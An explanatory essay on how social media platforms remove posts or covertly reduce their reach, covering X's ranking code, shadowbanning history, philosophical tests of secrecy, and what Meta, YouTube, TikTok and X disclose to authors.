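# Reduced reach and removal: why hidden influence on what people see is harder to hold to account

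## How platforms remove posts and how they reduce their reach

Content moderation is the work a social media company does to control what its users publish and see. The best-known form is removal, in which the company deletes a post or an account, or blocks all access to it. Another form is reach reduction, in which the company keeps a post available but lowers its reach, the number of people to whom the platform shows it. In *Do Not Recommend?*, the communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie (2022) counted Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Twitter (now X), TikTok, LinkedIn, Tumblr and Reddit among the platforms that use both methods.

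When a platform deletes a post, the author gets an alert and visitors find a notice in its place, so either can complain. A post with reduced reach looks the same as before to anyone who opens it. Its author sees only that fewer people saw it than hoped, which happens with most posts anyway. Whether outsiders can hold a company to account for what it suppresses therefore depends partly on the method it uses, which depends largely on how feeds work.

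### How a ranked feed is built

Twitter's feed was once little more than a list of posts and reposts from the accounts a user followed. The company began ranking posts by algorithm in 2016, according to computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). Order matters because people do not read to the end of their feeds. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in theirs.

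X is the best platform for seeing how a platform controls what people see, because it has published parts of its code, first in 2023, then in a large update in 2025 and a rewritten system in January 2026. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the 2025 version backwards from the finished timeline to the components that produce it.

Each time someone opens the main timeline, X first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers whose posts seem to match the user's interests. Speed matters most at this stage because the system only has to find plausible posts, which it can order later.

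X's code then filters out any post older than 48 hours, any duplicate and anything the user has already seen. X can also switch on filters that run after ranking and take out posts that Grok, its own language model, has flagged as spam, gore, adult content or violence.

Next, a machine-learning model predicts how the user would react to each remaining post. On X, it produces 15 probabilities for reactions such as a like, a reply or a repost. Narayanan finds that platforms use much the same logic, predicting a user's reaction from how similar users reacted to similar posts.

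The system then boils these predictions down to one number. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give X's rule as a weighted sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is the predicted probability of one kind of reaction, and each w is the weight the company gives it. In the 2023 system, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. Suppose a post has a predicted 10% chance of a like, 2% chance of a repost and 1% chance of a reply. Its score is 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.135 = 0.205, and about two-thirds of that comes from the reply, even though it is the least likely reaction.

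The 2026 system still adds up its predictions in this way, but X lowered the weight on replies from 13.5 to 5.0 in the figures it published in August 2026. If the other two weights were unchanged, the same post would score 0.12, about 40% less than before, without anyone having judged it.

The system can multiply a post's score by further factors before it ranks the posts. Bekavac and Mayer traced one reply, written by someone the viewer does not follow, through the 2025 code. The default settings multiply the reply's score by 0.75 because it comes from outside the viewer's network and by 0.75 again because it is a reply, which leaves 0.5625 of the original score. X can override these defaults, and the 2025 release does not include the values it actually used. Finally, the system sorts the posts from highest score to lowest and adds advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow.

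### Where each restriction acts

A company can intervene at any of these steps, and also outside the feed, in search or in the replies to a post.

| Restriction | Where it acts | Who can still find the post |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Before gathering: no post remains to gather | Nobody |
| Blocking in one country | At the viewer's location | Viewers everywhere else |
| Exclusion from recommendations | At gathering, or at a later filter | Usually followers, people who search, anyone with the link |
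| Delisting from search | In search results | Followers, readers of the feed, anyone with the link |
| Lowered score | Between prediction and ordering | Anyone who scrolls far enough |
| Hidden or lowered replies | In the ordering of a conversation | Readers who go through all the replies, visitors to the author's profile |

Blocking a post in one country removes it for people there but not for anyone else. Platforms usually do this in response to a legal demand; X's *Our range of enforcement options* mentions valid requests from an authorised body in a given country. Platforms could in principle reduce a post's reach only in certain countries too. In *Demoted, but not labelled*, the blogger onyxdigital read code that X released in August 2026 and found that the labels X attaches to posts have a field for the countries where they apply. The blogger could not establish whether X fills in that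 field when it labels spam replies.

Exclusion from recommendations and delisting from search are both kinds of visibility filtering. The company labels a post or an account, and rules then keep anything with that label out of certain places. A post hidden in one place may still appear in another. When YouTube began to recommend certain videos less in 2019, it said that they could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers. Tumblr, by contrast, used to let users publish explicit images and tag them "#porn", but a search for that tag returned nothing. Filtering can also apply to a whole account, and Fortune (2023) quoted a notice telling X users that the company might restrict their account's reach.

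Downranking, or demotion, lowers a post's score but leaves it eligible to be shown. Some writers use "demote" more broadly. *Amplification and Its Discontents* (2021), an essay by the legal scholar Daphne Keller published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, also applies the word to exclusion from recommendations. But the two measures have different effects. Using YouTube as an example, Gillespie explains that a video left out of the candidate pool will never be recommended, however far the user scrolls. A downranked video can still appear, even near the top, if it fits the user's query and viewing history well enough. A company can also apply either measure to only some users, for instance by age or region.

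X ranks replies separately. Its *California Terms of Service Report* for the second half of 2024 lists downranking in replies among its measures, and onyxdigital found a path in the newer code that sets a reply's ranking score to zero when the system classifies it as coordinated spam. The report also lists a more indirect measure, in which X stops people from liking, replying to or reposting a post. This keeps readers from spreading the post and leaves a ranking system that relies on reactions with fewer of them.

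### What a lower score does to reach

Suppose a feed holds ten posts, and the company halves the score of the second one, from 0.80 to 0.40.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.90 | **0.80** | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | **0.40** | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

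The post drops to seventh place. A reader who stops after five posts would have seen it before but now doesn't, so a 50% cut in its score eliminates its reach with this reader. The post that scored 0.55 moves up into view, so the reader sees no gap.

Other penalties in the same feed give quite different results. A 10% cut lowers the post's score to 0.72, which keeps it in second place. A 30% cut lowers the score to 0.56 and moves the post to fifth place, still in view. At 35%, the score falls to 0.52 and the post drops to sixth place, out of view. Halving the score of the last post in the list changes nothing, because it was already last.

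Let s be the post's score for a given reader, f the factor by which the company multiplies it, and c the score it has to beat to appear in the part of the feed that the reader gets through. The reader sees the post only if f × s is greater than c. In the example, c is 0.55, the fifth-best score among the other nine posts, so the reader misses the post if f is below about 0.69. But s and c differ from one reader to the next. Someone whose feed that day holds one post at 0.90 and nothing else above 0.35 would still find the halved post in second place. To calculate how much reach a penalty removes, one would need s and c for everyone who might have seen the post, and only the platform has those.

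The size of a factor also doesn't show why a platform applies it. By default, X multiplies the score of a stranger's reply by 0.5625, as noted above. This would lower the 0.80 post to 0.45 and also put it in seventh place. X applies the factor to every such reply, so it doesn't imply an objection to what the author wrote.

Real feeds have cut-offs other than the point where the reader stops scrolling. According to the blog walkthrough *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X's 2026 code selects 50 posts to show 35, because visibility checks after ranking will drop some of them. If a penalty pushes a post out of the selected 50, the post does not appear in that batch, so for that visit downranking has the same effect as exclusion.

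Demoting a post also reduces how many readers pass it on. Narayanan simulated a network in which each user who sees a post may share it, and lowered the chance of seeing it by a fixed percentage. Without a penalty, the post reached most of the network. A 10% reduction made little difference, but a 20% reduction cut the reach tenfold, and the post never spread beyond the part of the network closest to its author. The model is deliberately simple, and Narayanan attaches no importance to the particular numbers, but the general pattern carries over. Below some level of exposure, each reader brings in too few new ones, and the post stops spreading. Keller's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute reports an experiment in which Facebook demoted posts that outside fact-checkers had rated false, and their viewership fell by 80% on average. That average could come from a harsh penalty or from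 a fairly mild one that pushed many posts below the level of exposure they needed to keep spreading.

### From secret bans to "borderline" content

Secret restrictions are older than ranked feeds. Gillespie (2022), in *Reduction / Borderline Content / Shadowbanning*, traces the term "shadow ban" to bulletin board systems and other early online communities. It meant that a moderator made an offending user invisible to everybody else while everything appeared to work normally for the offender, whose only clue was that nobody ever answered. Users now apply the term to almost any unexplained loss of audience, and Gillespie sees a drawback in this broader use. Since today's measures are mostly partial, a company can truthfully deny that it shadow bans in the old sense while admitting elsewhere that it reduces reach.

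From about 2015, Facebook mentioned in passing that it reduced the spread of certain posts. In May 2018 it presented this as a general policy for content that broke no rule but that users had said they did not want, such as clickbait and sensationalism. That November its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued at greater length for penalising what he called borderline content, meaning posts that come close to breaking the rules. In January 2019 YouTube announced a similar policy, whose examples included videos about miracle cures and a flat earth. LinkedIn added limited visibility to its rules that December, and in July 2020 Twitter promised to limit the visibility of misleading posts about Covid-19 vaccines. TikTok's guidelines also came to include limited visibility. In 2023 Twitter extended reach limits to posts that might break its rules on hateful conduct.

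Zuckerberg argued that moving the line and deleting more material would not solve the problem because, wherever the company draws the line, people engage more with content as it gets closer, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. In a feed that ranks by predicted engagement, posts just inside the rules would then get some of the highest scores, and under a stricter rule the same would happen just inside the new line. Lowering the scores of posts near the line removes that advantage. Gillespie is not convinced by this theory of taste, and remarks that the two graphs in Zuckerberg's note look mathematical but are not. Zuckerberg also treats the appetite for such posts as a fact of nature, which lets the company act without admitting that its own ranking had been encouraging it. Part of his case holds without the graphs, though, because a company that wants less of something it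 is unwilling to forbid needs a tool other than deletion.

The other attraction of reducing reach was scale. Zuckerberg called AI that reports potentially problematic content the most important single improvement in enforcement, according to the extract from his note in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Facebook CEO regarding content governance & enforcement* (2018). This AI is a classifier, a model that learns from human raters' judgements of a large set of posts and imitates them on millions of others. It produces estimates, many of which fall in the middle. To decide on deletion, a company has to turn each estimate into a yes or a no, but it can lower a post's ranking score a little if the post is doubtful and a lot if it is bad. As far as Gillespie could tell, Facebook used the same classifiers for both purposes, removing the posts that scored highest and reducing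 the reach of those that came close. YouTube trained a separate classifier for reducing reach, gave its raters extra time and told them to look things up.

In July 2021 Facebook said that since the start of the pandemic it had removed over 18 million instances of Covid-19 misinformation, and had labelled and reduced the visibility of more than 167 million pieces of content, about nine times as many. The effects of such measures are harder to establish. YouTube claimed in 2019 that the time Americans spent watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to had fallen by 70% on average. Outsiders could hardly confirm this, since YouTube itself decided which videos counted as borderline.

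Companies also had reasons they did not publicize. Gillespie spoke informally with a dozen or more employees of five large platforms and heard that reducing a post's reach carries less political risk than removing it, at a time when conservative critics were protesting over deleted posts. Gillespie adds that a reduced post can keep earning advertising revenue from people who seek it out, and that the company need not write down exactly what is wrong with it. The conversations were off the record, so others cannot check them, but the motives are plausible for any company in that position.

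Gillespie concludes that reduction is a form of content moderation and that the public should judge it as one. Companies had tended to keep the two apart. Trust and safety teams removed posts, while recommendation teams, whose job was to keep users engaged, adjusted the ranking. YouTube announced its 2019 policy under a title about improving recommendations. Gillespie's definition is very wide, since every ranking puts something last, but he accepts this and counts even Facebook's decision to show less political content as moderation. A narrower test would separate reductions based on a judgement that the content is bad from those based on a general rule, such as X's lower weighting of strangers' replies. That test is hard to apply because both kinds lower a number in the same calculation, and in 2022 the companies published no data on which posts they had reduced or by how much.

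## When a restriction counts as covert

A restriction's severity, or how much reach a post or account loses, is separate from its secrecy, or what the company keeps from whom. Deleting an account is the harshest restriction available, but it is open if the company tells the owner. Taking 5% off a post's score without telling anyone is secret, even though it may not change who sees the post.

Writing about shadow bans often mixes the two. *Shadow banning*, a study of Latin American cases by Martínez Elebi and Cortés Roshdestvensky, describes a practice that "drastically reduces" a post's visibility, which would exclude mild penalties however well the company hid them. Its list of common forms also includes stopping a user from liking or replying to posts, which the user discovers on the first attempt. But the study also recognizes, as most definitions do not, that a company can hide things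 from readers as well as from the author. It calls the practice covert both because other users do not see the content and because the author does not learn of the sanction.

### Four questions about secrecy

A company can be open about one part of a restriction and silent about another, and it can treat authors and readers differently.

| | Author | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Could the author have read the rule before posting? | Can readers find out that posts of this kind get less reach? |
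| Application | Did the company tell the author that it restricted this post? | Can readers see that it did, for instance from a label? |
| Reason | Does the author know what was wrong with the post? | Do readers know? |
| Size | Does the author know how much reach the post lost? | Do readers know how much of this material they are missing? |

Knowing the rule is much less useful than knowing that the company applied it. Philosophers have debated the same distinction for nudges, which are changes in how options are presented that steer people without forbidding anything, such as smaller plates in a cafeteria. Ivanković and Engelen (2019), in *Nudging, Transparency, and Watchfulness*, discuss Luc Bovens's distinction between announcing the use of a type of technique and revealing each use of it. Bovens thought the announcement was not enough, because subliminal messages from a government are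 no more acceptable if it admits to sending them.

Another reason applies on platforms, where nobody can reliably predict from a rule how the company will apply it. *An end to shadow banning?* (Leerssen, 2023), a legal analysis of the EU's rules on moderation, mentions that Facebook's software once classified a picture of onions as overtly sexual. An onion seller who knew the rule on sexual images could not have predicted that.

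The audience column gets less attention. Even the notice that EU law requires goes only to the author, so a company can answer all four questions for the author while readers don't know that anything is missing.

Removal can be secret, as in the original shadow bans on early forums. Leerssen doubts that it can stay secret, because all likes and comments stop at once and the user can check by logging out or asking a friend. Only people who already had hardly any audience are likely to remain unaware.

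A company can also announce a measure that leaves no trace, as X did when it warned users about limits on their accounts' reach. YouTube did something similar with demonetisation, which cuts a video off from advertising revenue. Its payment statements did not break revenue down by video, so creators usually could not tell whether they had lost any this way. In 2018 YouTube began to show the monetisation status of each video, so the sanction was no longer covert, though it was no milder.

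### Detection, manipulation and publicity

Leerssen defines a shadow ban as a moderation sanction that the affected user cannot detect. A measure meets this definition only if it leaves no clear trace and the company does not disclose it. The definition covers both the old forum ban and the newer, partial measures. It also separates shadow bans from the more familiar complaint that platforms do not explain why they acted against one post and not another. With a shadow ban, people cannot tell which posts the platform acted against.

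If the definition of a covert restriction is based on detection, the answer depends on who is looking. Researchers built tools that could test instantly whether Twitter had delisted an account from search. If Twitter delisted two users in the same way and only one knew of the tools, then on a strict reading only the other was shadow banned. It is simpler to define covert restrictions by what the company withholds, and to treat detection as a separate fact that affects how long the secret lasts.

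The philosophers Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum focus on the person whose decisions someone is trying to steer, which in reach reduction is the reader. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily discover if they tried. Persuasion and coercion are open, since someone who gives in to an argument or a threat knows what influenced them. Suppose a company lowers the scores of posts by protesters, and a reader who takes the feed for a fair sample concludes that few people support the protest. Nothing in the feed would suggest to the reader that the sample is skewed.

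Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation need not be hidden. In one example, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she cancels the trip out of guilt. In another, an expert in online advertising who is about to turn 30 sees more and more ads for baby products. She knows exactly how the targeting works, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk adds that if manipulation has to be successfully hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the victim sees through it. Whether a company manipulates people would then depend on how alert those people are, and governments could try to solve the problem by educating the public instead of restraining the company.

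Klenk proposes instead that manipulation is careless influence, in which the manipulator wants a certain effect and does not care whether the method shows people any reasons they have for acting that way. The examples are convincing, and the point about discovery also counts against defining shadow bans by detection. But they show only that secrecy and manipulation can occur separately, so a restriction can be covert or manipulative without being both.

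The publicity test addresses the separate question of when secrecy is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) traces the idea to Immanuel Kant, who held in 1795 that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if their guiding principle is incompatible with publicity. The political philosopher John Rawls later required that people know the rules of their institutions, know what those rules demand of them and be able to check that others comply.

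Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein took a weaker version of the principle from Rawls for their book *Nudge* (2008). *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* (Hansen and Jespersen, 2013) explains that, under this version, a government should not adopt a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its citizens. The government would be embarrassed if such a policy came out, and it treats citizens as tools by hiding what it could not defend. Thaler and Sunstein recommend the principle to the private sector too, so one can also ask whether a platform could defend a restriction if everyone knew about it.

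Hansen and Jespersen object that being able to defend a policy if needed is not enough, because a company with a good defence ready could pass the test and never tell anyone about the policy. Thaler and Sunstein themselves reject subliminal advertising even if the advertiser discloses it in advance, because people cannot see it at work. Hansen and Jespersen therefore call a nudge transparent only if the people it affects can reasonably be expected to work out both its aim and its method from the nudge itself. A sticker beside a light switch meets this standard, but a smaller cafeteria plate does not. The standard is too strict to be much use for feeds, since no reader can work out from a list of posts why they appear in that order, whether or not the company has penalised any of them.

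The powerful also pass the publicity test too easily. Kant thought a large state's plan to absorb a small neighbour would fail the test, because other states would unite against the plan once they heard of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the plan would pass if nobody was likely to intervene. A platform whose users have nowhere else to go could likewise announce very harsh restrictions with little risk to itself. The test is still useful for judging whether a company has a good reason for its secrecy, but one first has to use the four questions to establish what it is keeping secret.

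### Reduced compared with what?

It can be hard to tell when a company has reduced a post's reach, because every post in a ranked feed has to go somewhere, and a place near the bottom is not in itself a penalty. Leerssen describes this as a problem of counterfactuals, because ranking treats every post differently and so there is no ordinary treatment to compare with. He quotes the legal scholar Rachel Griffin, who asks what level of algorithmic visibility anyone has a right to. The opposite complaint, that platforms amplify harmful posts, has the same problem. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Keller writes that one could say a platform amplifies whatever it puts in the middle of the screen instead of at the bottom edge.

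Chronological order is the most obvious baseline, because everyone understands it and outsiders can reconstruct it for the accounts a user follows. But it classifies far too many posts as reduced. If the ranking system moves the oldest of ten posts to the top, the other nine each drop one place, and all nine count as reduced. Chronological order is also not neutral, since it favours people who post often. And it gives no baseline for posts from accounts the user does not follow, which would not appear in a chronological feed.

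Leerssen prefers to use the score without the penalty as the baseline. Facebook, like X, gives each post a relevance score based mainly on predicted engagement. It then runs "integrity processes" that lower the scores of posts classified as, for example, spam or borderline content. Leerssen counts a later cut to the relevance score as a demotion if it is made for some purpose other than engagement. In the ten-post feed described earlier, the company demoted a post by cutting its score from 0.80 to 0.40, regardless of where the post ended up in the feed.

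The company has both numbers, so it can always tell whether it demoted a post, but not exactly how much reach the post lost. Early readers' reactions influence later ranking, and nobody knows how the post would have done without the demotion. Leerssen suggests comparing an account's demoted posts with its other posts, but expects only rough estimates. Leerssen would not exempt small penalties from notice, because any threshold would depend on a figure that nobody can calculate precisely.

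This baseline is weak because it depends on how the company has built its software. In 2016 Facebook added new reactions, including an "Angry" one, and at first counted them as stronger engagement than a like. It later noticed that angry reactions were correlated with disinformation and other low-quality posts, and set their weight to zero. Suppose an angry reaction had counted as five likes, and a post had a predicted 10% chance of a like and 6% chance of an angry reaction. Setting the weight to zero would cut the post's score from 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40 to 0.10. The post would lose three-quarters of its score, but Leerssen's baseline would not count this as a demotion because Facebook applied no penalty to the post.

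Leerssen accepts this gap and warns that a duty to disclose demotions may push companies to move their most controversial measures into parts of the system that the law does not cover. Leerssen still wants separate safeguards for penalties, because they let a company single out particular content for any reason, whereas changing the weight of a reaction affects its targets only indirectly.

A third option is to compare a post with similar ones, for example by the same author or on other topics. This doesn't require the company's internal scores, and it would detect the change to angry reactions, because posts that provoke anger would fall behind those that don't. But a gap can also come from a bored audience or stronger competition. And if the company penalises a whole account, all of the author's posts lose reach, so comparing them with each other won't reveal the penalty.

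The score without the penalty is the best of these baselines for telling an author whether the company restricted a post, because it gives a definite yes or no. Similar posts are more useful for estimating how much reach the post lost and for catching changes inside the scoring itself. Comparison with chronological order reveals something about a feed as a whole, but very little about any single post.

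### Hard cases

Suppose a platform lowers the score of every post that contains a link and tells nobody. Even if outsiders can measure the penalty, it is covert because the company has not disclosed the rule, its application, its reason or its size to authors or readers. One might still hesitate to call it a sanction in Leerssen's sense, since it singles out no author and involves no judgement of what the post says. The publicity test is inconclusive here because the same line of code could be described as "we favour posts that keep people reading here", which is easy to defend in public, or as "we hide links to our competitors", which is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies this as a general weakness of Kant's test, since a principle passes more easily the more broadly one words it.

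A restriction can also be covert in its application even though the rule is public, because the platform does not tell people when it applies the rule to them. In 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend borderline videos less, but a channel owner could not tell from the announcement whether a particular video counted as borderline. A company that answers complaints by pointing to its published policy is telling the truth, but it does not tell the people complaining whether the policy was applied to them.

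A company may have a good reason not to tell spammers that it has restricted them, because a spammer who finds out can open a new account. The restriction is covert, but that alone does not make it wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a police operation against the mafia. If the police announced the date, the gangsters would hide, so a plan that includes the date fails the publicity test even though it is not unjust.

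The solution is to publish a more general policy. American agencies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, which keeps the individual answer secret but still lets people debate the practice of refusing. A platform can similarly announce that it does not notify commercial spammers, and EU law contains a narrow exception of roughly this kind. However, ordinary users whom the system mistakes for spammers are not notified either.

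A learned model can cause a similar loss of reach without anyone deciding that it should. For example, a model trained on past reactions might learn that posts about town budgets get few replies, and score the topic low. The platform would have no rule to publish and no separate penalty to remove from the score. Only a comparison with similar posts would reveal the pattern. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would not call this manipulation, because on their account someone has to intend the influence to be hidden.

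At this stage it is better described as an unnoticed effect of ranking than as a covert restriction. It becomes a covert restriction once the company discovers the effect and chooses to keep it and say nothing. Hansen and Jespersen reason similarly about nudges. Every cafeteria has to arrange its food somehow, but someone who arranges it to change what people eat takes on a responsibility for that. The drawback of a test based on what the company knows is that a company can pass it by never checking. The exception for unnoticed effects does not cover the classifiers that Facebook and YouTube trained to find borderline posts, because the companies chose what the classifiers should look for, even if nobody can explain a particular score.

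An unpopular post may reach fewer people than one with a heavy penalty, but the company has no penalty to disclose. The author can't tell the two cases apart by reach alone, and Leerssen expects suspicions of shadow banning to continue even if platforms report every demotion. Still, an author who can count on being notified of every penalty can conclude from the lack of a notice that there was none, and look for the cause in the post, the audience or a general change to the ranking. If the company notifies people only some of the time, an author who receives no notice can't tell whether the post was penalized.

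## What platforms disclose about reduced reach

Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram), YouTube, TikTok and X all publish rules on which posts they show to fewer people. They differ more in what they tell an author after applying a rule. EU law gives users there a right to a notice, so the table describes what the companies offer users in general.

| Company | What it reduces | What the author can learn | Appeal | Figures on reduced reach |
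|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Instagram posts outside its Recommendation Guidelines; on Facebook, clickbait and some posts that may break the rules | On Instagram, which posts it won't recommend | On Instagram, yes | Occasional totals, as during the pandemic |
| YouTube | Borderline videos, in recommendations | The general rule | None against the borderline classification | A 70% fall in watch time, claimed in 2019 |
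| TikTok | Videos it considers unsuitable for its main feed | The status of each video, in that video's analytics | Yes | Mostly counts of removals instead |
| X | Posts that break its rules, suspected spam, posts it judges to be low quality | A notice on some posts and a monthly summary of labels | Yes, against the notices | 81% less reach for restricted posts, claimed in 2023 |

### Meta, YouTube and TikTok

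Instagram has one set of rules for what people may post and a stricter set for what it will recommend. A picture that breaks only the stricter rules stays on the author's profile, but Instagram keeps it off the Explore page and out of other recommendations to people who don't follow the author. Instagram says the recommendation rules are stricter because recommendations show people content they have not chosen to follow, according to Carolina Are's *‘Sexy jail’ and performative transparency* (2026), a London School of Economics study.

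Under the stricter rules, Instagram won't recommend a post that "may be sexually explicit" or suggestive, and a photo of someone wearing transparent clothes can count as one. The researcher Carolina Are objects that the word "may" leaves the decision entirely to Instagram. The company can also stop recommending a whole account, for instance because its owner bought likes or Meta has banned it from advertising.

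Instagram previously did not tell people when it had barred their posts from recommendations, according to the BBC's *How to check if your Instagram posts are being hidden*. It now tells them in Account Status, a page in the app's settings where they can see the affected posts and ask for another review. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said the aim was transparency.

Meta later added a category called "Your Content Reach" for posts that Instagram will not recommend even to existing followers. The Art Newspaper's *Invisible by numbers* (2023) found that the category seemed to be active only in Europe and that its guidelines were scant and vague. The EU's disclosure duties had begun to apply to the largest platforms weeks before the article appeared in September 2023, which may explain why Europeans got the category first. The Markup's *What to Do If You Think You’ve Been Shadowbanned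 on Instagram* (2024) found little documentation of when users could appeal, and noted that Instagram could treat identical posts by different users completely differently.

In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that the company was dropping most demotions of posts that its systems only predicted might break the rules, and would require more confidence for the remaining demotions. Meta also ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, and so stopped demoting posts that American fact-checkers had rated false. Such demotion had cut viewership by 80% on average in the Facebook experiment described earlier.

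Kaplan estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, but gave no error rate for demotions and no number of posts affected. An author whose reach rose that spring could not tell whether Facebook had lifted a penalty.

YouTube does not show creators whether its classifier has labelled a video borderline, so they have no decision to appeal. TikTok shows whether it can recommend a video, but according to Are, users have to check the analytics of each post separately. Instagram puts this information for all posts on one page.

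### How creators judged Account Status

Carolina Are surveyed 100 people who post pole dancing content on Instagram, as a hobby or for a living. Instagram had apologised to pole dancers in 2019 for hiding posts under their most-used hashtags, which it called an error, so this group had long experience of reduced reach.

LSE's *Instagram’s Account Status tools criticised as opaque, ineffective and discriminatory by creators* (2026) reports that 65% of survey respondents said notices about the Recommendation Guidelines had not improved their experience of Instagram, and 72% said the same of being able to appeal. Respondents complained that the notices did not explain why Instagram had demoted a post or how to avoid it next time. Some won an appeal and then saw Instagram flag the same post again, while others never learned the outcome. Some paid for a Meta Verified subscription hoping for better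 support but got generic replies. Many had begun to censor themselves.

Are calls the tool "performative transparency", meaning that it protects Meta from accusations of secrecy without telling users much. The percentages alone are not enough to support that conclusion. They come from a group that Instagram restricts unusually often. Are belongs to that group, has a pole dancing account with more than 31,400 followers, and describes the research as academic activism. The survey also asked whether people's experience had improved, which is different from whether the notices were accurate.

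The complaints about missing explanations are stronger evidence because they concern what Instagram's Account Status tool contains. Authors can see there that Instagram has restricted a post, but they find little about the reason and no figure for the reach lost.

Meta denies censoring people for belonging to a group or for their advocacy. This general denial addresses bias but not the complaints about explanations and appeals. Meta still defends the tool with the argument Mosseri made at the launch, that people should be able to find out when Instagram has stopped recommending their posts.

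### X's notices and the 81% figure

In April 2023 Twitter, now X, announced a policy under the slogan "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach". It would leave up some posts that broke its rules, but show them to fewer people and put a notice on them. Both the author and readers can see the notice, so X discloses more here than Instagram, whose Account Status is visible only to the account's owner. The author can appeal, and X does not place advertisements beside the post.

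X uses the same notice, a general message that it has limited the post's visibility, for restrictions that vary widely in severity. The mildest options X lists include leaving a post out of search results. Harsher ones include removing it from the timeline of accounts a user follows, so that even the author's followers miss it, and showing it only on the author's profile.

In July 2023 X reported that restricted posts got 81% less reach than unrestricted ones. This is the most specific figure any of the four companies has given for its own restrictions, but it compares two groups of posts that already differed before X restricted one of them. If hateful posts come mostly from small accounts, they would have had less reach anyway, and the figure overstates the effect of the restriction. The figure could also be too low, if hateful posts provoke more replies than ordinary posts and would otherwise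 have had more reach, as Zuckerberg's theory of borderline content implies.

X also said that more than a third of authors deleted the post after learning of the restriction, and that only 4% appealed. That September, Fortune found that it was unclear how appeals worked, so the low appeal rate might not mean that authors accepted the decision.

X also reduces reach for other reasons. X's *About specific instances when a post's reach may be limited* mentions posts that X judges to be low quality, posts that its systems identify as spam, and accounts that many others have blocked or muted. It also says that X constantly runs experiments that may limit the reach of certain posts. X does not promise on that page to notify the author in any of these cases. Until August 2026, an author whose post had no notice therefore knew only that X had not publicly accused it of breaking a rule.

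### The August 2026 release

X had published ranking code before. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported that researchers found the January version of little use for understanding how the platform worked. Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, doubted in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that publishing part of the code would bring clarity, because Grok's role in choosing posts was unclear.

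The code X released on 13 August 2026 was 10 to 15 times as large as before, according to a TechCrunch report quoted on Slashdot, and included the filters and the weights on different reactions. The weights are useful only while they are current. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, which discussed the 2023 release, noted that platforms change their weights often and that Twitter had already updated the published file once.

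The August code also includes the names of the labels that trigger visibility filtering. Begeek's *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026) found labels for spam, violence, impersonation, hateful content and several kinds of adult content. A "civic integrity" label, which X says it reserves for critical cases, can confine a post to its author's profile after a user reports it. Begeek saw no label that clearly targeted political views, which fits X's claim that it does not limit posts for their opinions. But the ranking model can lower a post's score without any label, so the list is not enough to confirm that claim.

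X withheld the instructions it gives to the language model that looks for coordinated spam. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability*, by the same blogger as *Demoted, but not labelled*, found a comment in the code explaining that X left them out to make the system harder to game. These instructions contain much of the rule for what counts as spam, so outsiders can see what happens to a reply after the model flags it but not what the model looks for. X also published only a small demonstration version of its ranking model, about three gigabytes, and uses a larger one in production, so outsiders can follow the calculation but cannot reproduce the scores that real posts receive.

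### What "Under the Hood" shows

Alongside the code, X began testing a tool called Under the Hood. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes the company's stated goal of letting people find out for themselves whether a platform was limiting their reach. The labels in the tool are internal tags that the filtering rules act on, and are separate from the public notices X has used since 2023. To use the tool, accounts had to be at least a year old and have posted at least ten times in the previous month.

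Roboin Blog's *I tried X's official shadowban checker* (2026) reproduces one of these reports in full. The account had posted 383 times in July, and X had put a label called SPAM_HIGH_RECALL on two of those posts, or 0.52%. According to the report, the label applies to posts that "may contain spam". In machine learning, a system with high recall catches most of its targets, but usually also raises more false alarms. Because of the label, X did not recommend either post to non-followers. The account itself had no labels.

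Roboin Blog called this a major step forward, since X had not disclosed such information before, but could not tell which two posts X had labelled. X did not generate the report until 8 August, between eight and 38 days after the posts went up. If X still drops posts from the main timeline after 48 hours, as in the 2025 code, a successful appeal would come too late to put the post back in people's feeds.

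The tool may miss some demotions. When X's code sets a spam reply's ranking score to zero, it also calls a function to label the reply. onyxdigital found that this function skips the label if the author has a high internal reputation score or a grey badge, which X gives to governments and multilateral organisations. The reply's score still drops to zero.

X can therefore demote a reply by a government account without creating the label that Under the Hood would display. The blogger notes that, for coordinated spam, an earlier filter usually keeps these accounts from being examined, so the missing label mostly affects a protected author further up the same thread. But a second path, for conversations in which at least one of the two accounts has more than 15,000 followers, has no such filter.

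The blogger had not seen the tool but inferred from the code that it showed only labels. The report on Roboin Blog supports this inference, because it has fields for labels on posts and accounts but none for a ranking score. Only X knows how often it demotes replies in this way. The code counts how often it skips the label, so X could publish the number.

### Legal demands and the 5% condition

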